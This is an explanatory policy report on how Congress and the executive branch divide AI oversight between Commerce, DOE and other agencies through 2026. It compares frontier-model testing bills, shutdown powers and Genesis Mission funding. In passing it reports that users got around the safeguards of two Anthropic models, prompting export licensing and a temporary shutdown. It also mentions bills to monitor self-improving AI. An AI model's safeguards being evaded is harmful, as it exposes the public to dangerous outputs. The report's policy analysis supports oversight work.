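In 2026 the Commerce bills became much tougher. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill again sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, but now counts later modifications as well as the original training. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version would have let the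 commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even one a company used only internally. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects.

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in Commerce with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens afterwards:

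- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, internal or external. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities.

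Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. They published an outline two weeks before the draft (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican behind any of the three current texts. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

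Hashim and colleagues describe no role for DOE in any of these bills. Commerce could presumably still ask the laboratories for help with nuclear questions or computing, but DOE would not decide whether to release or block a model. A narrower House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, also assigns its work to Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have Commerce's CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own.

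A few members of Congress would use neither department. Mills reports that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would create a new department (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

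| Members | Bill | Agency | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchin, Murkowski | DOE AI Act (2024) | DOE | Build AI for government; evaluate risks, with companies free to refuse |
| Hawley, Blumenthal | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | DOE | Test frontier models; companies must take part |
| Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn | Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Commerce | Put the existing testing body into law |
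| Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Commerce | Guard against extreme risks |
| Trahan | FRONTIER Act (2026, revised) | Commerce | Oversee independent verifiers; block dangerous models |
| Schiff | MONITOR Act (2026) | Commerce | Approve models before release |
| Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Commerce | Test inside companies; set standards; block release |
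| Gottheimer, Lawler | American AI Security Act (2026) | NSA | Review models before release |
| Lieu, N. Moran | "Kill switch" bill (2026) | Homeland Security | Order emergency shutdowns |
| Sanders, Casar | Superintelligence ban (2026) | New AI department | Enforce a ban; oversee advanced AI |

### Who has the secret knowledge?

DOE's best argument for testing frontier models is its expertise in nuclear weapons. Fu told the Energy Committee in September 2024 that NNSA had been evaluating both open and proprietary models since before Biden's executive order. NNSA paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts to compare the models' capabilities. An office in Commerce would still need someone from the weapons program to check a model's answers, and Romney's bill, which would have made Commerce responsible for nuclear risk, would not have changed that.

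Other agencies hold the knowledge about other threats. Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities, according to Mills. DOE itself works with the health and defense departments on biology. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to have DOE run the nuclear tests, but a weak reason to put it in charge of all the other tests.

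Hickenlooper sat on the Energy Committee and had cosponsored the bill for Commerce's AI Safety Institute. At the 2024 hearing he praised DOE's expertise and computers, then asked Fu how the department worked with NIST and other agencies on AI safety. Fu said DOE was negotiating a memorandum of understanding with the institute and hoped to bring NNSA's testing experience to it. Hickenlooper suggested that the White House science office coordinate the agencies' efforts. Neither proposed that DOE take over the institute's job.

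Some of that cooperation began soon after, in November 2024, when the institute formed a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. Its members included DOE and ten of the national laboratories. Commerce chaired the taskforce, and the laboratories supplied knowledge that Commerce lacked. But this shared testing rested on agreements between agencies, which a later administration could drop.

### Who can work with the companies?

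Commerce has the advantage in working with AI companies. In August 2024, its AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST also routinely writes technical standards with industry, so it can turn a useful test into one that many companies adopt. DOE has worked with AI companies too, but mostly as a customer or research partner, or on nuclear questions.

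Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make goodwill less important, because a company would have to cooperate or stay off the market. But testers learn more when engineers explain how a model works than when they send only the minimum the law requires. Companies would also have to trust DOE with their model weights. Foreign spies already target DOE's laboratories, and they would have much more reason to if the laboratories held every American frontier model.

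Commerce's relationship with the companies is no longer purely cooperative, either. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to get a license before sharing its Mythos and Fable models with foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, after a report that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mills writes that Anthropic temporarily disabled both models worldwide. On 26 June Commerce let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce therefore has power over a dangerous model that DOE lacks, but that power may make companies hesitate to volunteer bad news to it.

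### Should one department build and judge AI?

Manchin's bill gave DOE the job of building frontier models and the job of testing them, and he listed the two together in his opening statement at the 2024 hearing. Combining them has some merit, because people who have trained large models know where they tend to fail. DOE also does not sell chatbots, so it would gain no market share by failing a company's product.

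DOE would still have interests to protect. It would be judging companies that supply its laboratories, and it would have weights and training data that its own model builders would find very useful. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not require DOE to separate its testers from its model builders or bar it from using what it receives for other work. That omission became more important two months after the senators introduced the bill, when Trump put DOE in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to build AI for science.

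DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, is a cautionary example because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said that promoting the industry weakened the commission's safety regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to a separate regulator.

Commerce has a milder version of the same conflict, because its mission includes helping American companies sell their products abroad. But it does not train its own frontier models, and the independent verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would give the department somewhat less influence over the test results. If Commerce made the decisions and DOE ran only the nuclear tests, DOE's conflict of interest would matter less, but it would still matter because hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories can check those tests.

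## What Congress funded and what stalled

Neither of the 2024 bills became law. The DOE AI Act reached the Senate calendar, the list of bills ready for a floor vote, in November 2024, but both it and H.R. 9671 died when that Congress ended in January 2025. A few web pages wrongly imply that the DOE AI Act was still pending in 2026.

DOE could already work on AI without the bill. Since January 2021, the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program* has required the energy secretary to run AI research and development across the department.

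### The money for FASST

President Biden requested $455 million for FASST for fiscal year 2025. The Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 118-205* recommended $100 million to implement it and at least $160 million for AI across the Office of Science. The committee wanted DOE's advanced computing research office to lead the department's AI work. But it was concerned about the cost and power consumption of the next supercomputers and told DOE to present a plan before spending anything on the upgrades.

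The Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 1 August 2024, according to the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024). The bill would have raised the computing office's budget by 12.7% to $1.15 billion, while the House committee proposed $1.11 billion. A year earlier, both chambers had wanted to cut that office's budget. DOE's supporters had made some progress, even though the Senate committee offered FASST less than a quarter of the request.

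None of these increases took effect. Congress passed a full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 instead of finishing its regular spending bills, and President Trump signed it on 15 March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The stopgap kept most DOE accounts at their 2024 amounts. DOE could still spend its general research funds on AI, but it did not receive the $100 million for FASST.

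### Section 50404 of the reconciliation law

Congress did provide new money for DOE's AI models four months later, through budget reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority, and the resulting law can provide money without waiting for the annual appropriations bills. Trump signed the law on 4 July 2025.

In reconciliation, committees draft the parts of the law that cover their own subjects. *Public Law 119–21* (2025) places section 50404, "Transformational artificial intelligence models," in Title V, the Energy Committee's part. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, chaired the committee by then. The committee had earlier approved the DOE AI Act without a dollar figure, but section 50404 included funding.

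Section 50404 requires the energy secretary to have the national laboratories work with US industry to clean and organize DOE's scientific data so that AI models can use it. The secretary must also start "seed efforts" for self-improving AI models for science and engineering, using that data. DOE must give scientists access to the models through an "American science cloud," a system of government, university and private computing. The law also allows DOE to use the data to develop better microchips.

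The section provided $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, which is a sixteenth of what the original DOE AI Act would have authorized for a single year. The data and model-building parts of Manchin's plan survived in much smaller form, but the research centers, the hiring target and the program for evaluating AI risks did not survive.

The law does not define "self-improving." It could mean a model that updates itself after each experiment, or one that helps design its own successor, the kind of AI some members of Congress wanted Commerce to monitor in 2026. The phrase "seed efforts" and the focus on science suggest something closer to the first. Still, Congress told DOE to start building such models but did not ask it to test them for safety.

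The same law gave NNSA another $115 million to use AI in its own missions.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and put DOE in charge, working with the White House science office. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) describes the plan for a single platform that would draw on federal scientific datasets. DOE would use it to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

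Much of this was already in FASST, which also combined scientific data, supercomputers and specialized models. The order gave DOE the presidential backing that FASST's supporters had wanted, but committed no money.

DOE announced $320 million in first awards about two weeks later. Argonne, Stevens's laboratory, received $30 million to lead a consortium that would build the self-improving models, and four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* attributes the $320 million to the reconciliation law and "other DOE appropriations," but Section 50404 can account for at most $150 million of it. Zhang also found that DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before Genesis existed, so DOE was partly relabeling older work.

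In spring 2026, DOE invited research teams to compete for another $293 million. *The Genesis Mission*, a notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, lists six DOE offices behind the call, including those for nuclear energy, electricity and environmental cleanup. That suggests the money came from budgets Congress had already given those offices rather than a new fund for Genesis.

DOE received far more proposals than it could fund. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who runs Genesis, said there were more than 5,000, about two and a half times as many as for DOE's next largest call, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). DOE chose 278 projects in July. The first-year total was 297 after another round in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super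 Intelligence* (2026). The October round included $159 million for larger, second-phase projects, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

#### What was in the $5 billion?

The largest figure, more than $5 billion for Genesis, came from a White House announcement in July 2026 and was not a new appropriation. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls it "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, which would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* described the announcement as part of an effort to steer federal research dollars toward AI.

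Some of these commitments also depended on money the agencies did not have yet. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to Skinner of the research policy group SSTI. Congress had not passed the 2027 budget at the time.

Companies and other partners separately pledged more than $800 million by July, including computing credits, access to AI models, staff expertise and some cash, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Industry's pledges had reached $2.5 billion by November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Free computing time is useful to a laboratory, but DOE cannot use it to pay scientists or repair a building. Companies also presumably value their credits at the prices they charge, which may be well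 above what the credits cost them to provide.

| Sum | When | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | July 2025 | New appropriation in section 50404 |
| $115 million | July 2025 | New appropriation for NNSA in the same law |
| $320 million in awards | December 2025 | Partly section 50404, partly other DOE funds |
| $293 million call for projects | Spring 2026 | Apparently the existing budgets of six DOE offices |
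| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Current and expected budgets of more than 15 agencies |
| More than $800 million, later $2.5 billion | July and November 2026 | Partners' pledges, much of them in computing and model access |

These sums overlap, so adding them would overstate Genesis's funding. Only the $265 million from the reconciliation law is clearly new federal money in the table.

The July announcement also changed DOE's position among the agencies. NSF and NIST, its main rivals in the earlier debates, agreed to contribute to research that would use a DOE-built platform. Manchin had wanted something like this in 2024, when he complained that other agencies were recreating DOE's work. In December, Gil had told Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, that other agencies were asking DOE to help them avoid duplication. But the White House now described Genesis as "led by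 the White House" and DOE as where it began.

#### Gil's case to Congress

Gil explained Genesis to the House Science Committee in December 2025. He said AI models could be 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that the United States could not let an adversary get there first. Speeding up one calculation that much does not speed up a whole research project equally, because scientists still have to run experiments and check the results.

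He gave the committee no timeframe for the mission. He proposed to judge it by computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. These measures would show whether DOE had built a useful platform, but not whether it had doubled the productivity of American science.

Gil called data "the heart of the equation." Almost a year later he told Wilkinson that preparing DOE's datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort." By then, the money that section 50404 provided for this work had expired. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge had warned the Energy Committee in 2024 that people underestimated the work.

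### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Deborah Ross of North Carolina, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee's energy subcommittee, told the December hearing that she was enthusiastic about Genesis but that the administration's cuts to DOE would damage it. According to Zhang, she cited billions of dollars in canceled grants, the firing of "world-class scientists" and a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science for fiscal 2026.

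The administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or about 13%. A Congressional Research Service budget table shows that the 7% reduction was for DOE as a whole.

The fiscal 2026 spending law passed the Senate with 82 votes (Noll, Ross et al., 2026), and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026. It gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion, $160 million more than the year before, and the Senate Appropriations Committee listed AI among the office's priorities. Ross's objection had support from both parties, at least on the size of the science budget.

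In its April 2026 request for fiscal 2027, the administration again proposed cutting the Office of Science, this time by $1.1 billion. It also requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum that would oversee Genesis. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* said the new office would also support several AI supercomputers. The budget for biological and environmental research would fall by more than half, from $854 million to $396 million.

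The White House asked Congress to increase AI funding and cut funding for the rest of DOE's science by almost as much. The total for all the programs under Gil would have risen by only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

The $1.2 billion would also have come from unspent balances, in this case those in the 2021 infrastructure law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). DOE could spend those balances only once, so the new office would have needed another source of money later.

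Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that in November 2026 Gil pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. A few days later, he told Wilkinson in an interview that partners were contributing but that the program was "limited" by funding, and that he was asking Congress for more.

The budget requests support the critics' argument, since the administration twice proposed deep cuts to other science and the second time also proposed a large new AI office. The awards are harder to judge. A team that uses AI to design a better reactor material is still doing materials research, so a Genesis grant does not necessarily take money from that field. It may take money from a team in the same field that does not use AI, but the announced totals do not show what the six offices would have funded otherwise.

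The Energy Sciences Coalition, which had supported the DOE AI Act, asked Congress to fund the Office of Science's core needs before adding money for AI. Its *ESC FY 2026 Office of Science Conference Statement* (2025) called for $9.5 billion for the office. After that, the coalition would support up to $5 billion more for Genesis, quantum research, fusion and microelectronics, but Congress provided neither sum.

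### The unfinished 2027 budget

Appropriators in both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request but were willing to fund some of the work through DOE's existing offices. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, including more for AI and Genesis, according to the committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*. The bill would also restore most of the money for biological and environmental research. According to the AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, the committee supported Genesis but asked DOE for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs.

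The Senate committee's November draft recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson. That ceiling is 39% of the administration's request for the new office and only slightly more than the $455 million Biden had sought for FASST two years earlier.

As of early December 2026, the House and Senate had not agreed on a final bill. DOE and its laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that was due to expire at midnight on 11 December.

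These sums are all far smaller than what technology companies spend. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but Amazon's planned spending averages more per day than the Senate's draft would allow Genesis in a year. The $2.4 billion a year in the original DOE AI Act would have matched about four days of it.

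DOE therefore has little chance of building the largest general-purpose models on its own. It can still train specialized models on its own data and adapt commercial ones. Stevens's case for DOE in 2023 was strongest for this kind of work. The partners' pledges of model access and computing fit that approach, but they leave Genesis dependent on companies whose priorities may change.

### Would any bill make Genesis permanent?

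Any president can revoke an executive order. Gil told Axios in June 2026 that his work would survive only if Congress increased research funding and passed a bipartisan law establishing Genesis. He said he was discussing such a law with members of both parties in the House and Senate.

Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, had already introduced a bill in the House on 2 December 2025 to write Trump's order into law. The *GENESIS Act* (2025) has one operative sentence, which provides that the order "shall have the force and effect of law." If it passed, a future president could not revoke the order without Congress. Kennedy's office said the bill "empowers our National Laboratories" to combine AI, data and researchers, but the text adds no money and no powers beyond those in the order.

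Gil wanted a bipartisan law, but the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*, lists two Republican cosponsors and no Democrats. The bill went to the House Science Committee the day Kennedy introduced it, and wtfvote.us' *GENESIS Act* lists no later action.

The GENESIS Act does not revive the DOE AI Act's research centers, hiring target or reports on foreign visitors. Congress has not passed any other successor to Manchin's bill.

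Congress also has not passed a law to have the national laboratories host private companies' frontier training runs. The Department of Energy (DOE) has made narrower arrangements with industry under its existing powers. Its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists three computing projects with private partners: Lux with the chipmaker AMD, and Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia. These partners mainly supply chips and cloud computing. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that wanted to train its next model at a national laboratory would still have to negotiate its own agreement with DOE.
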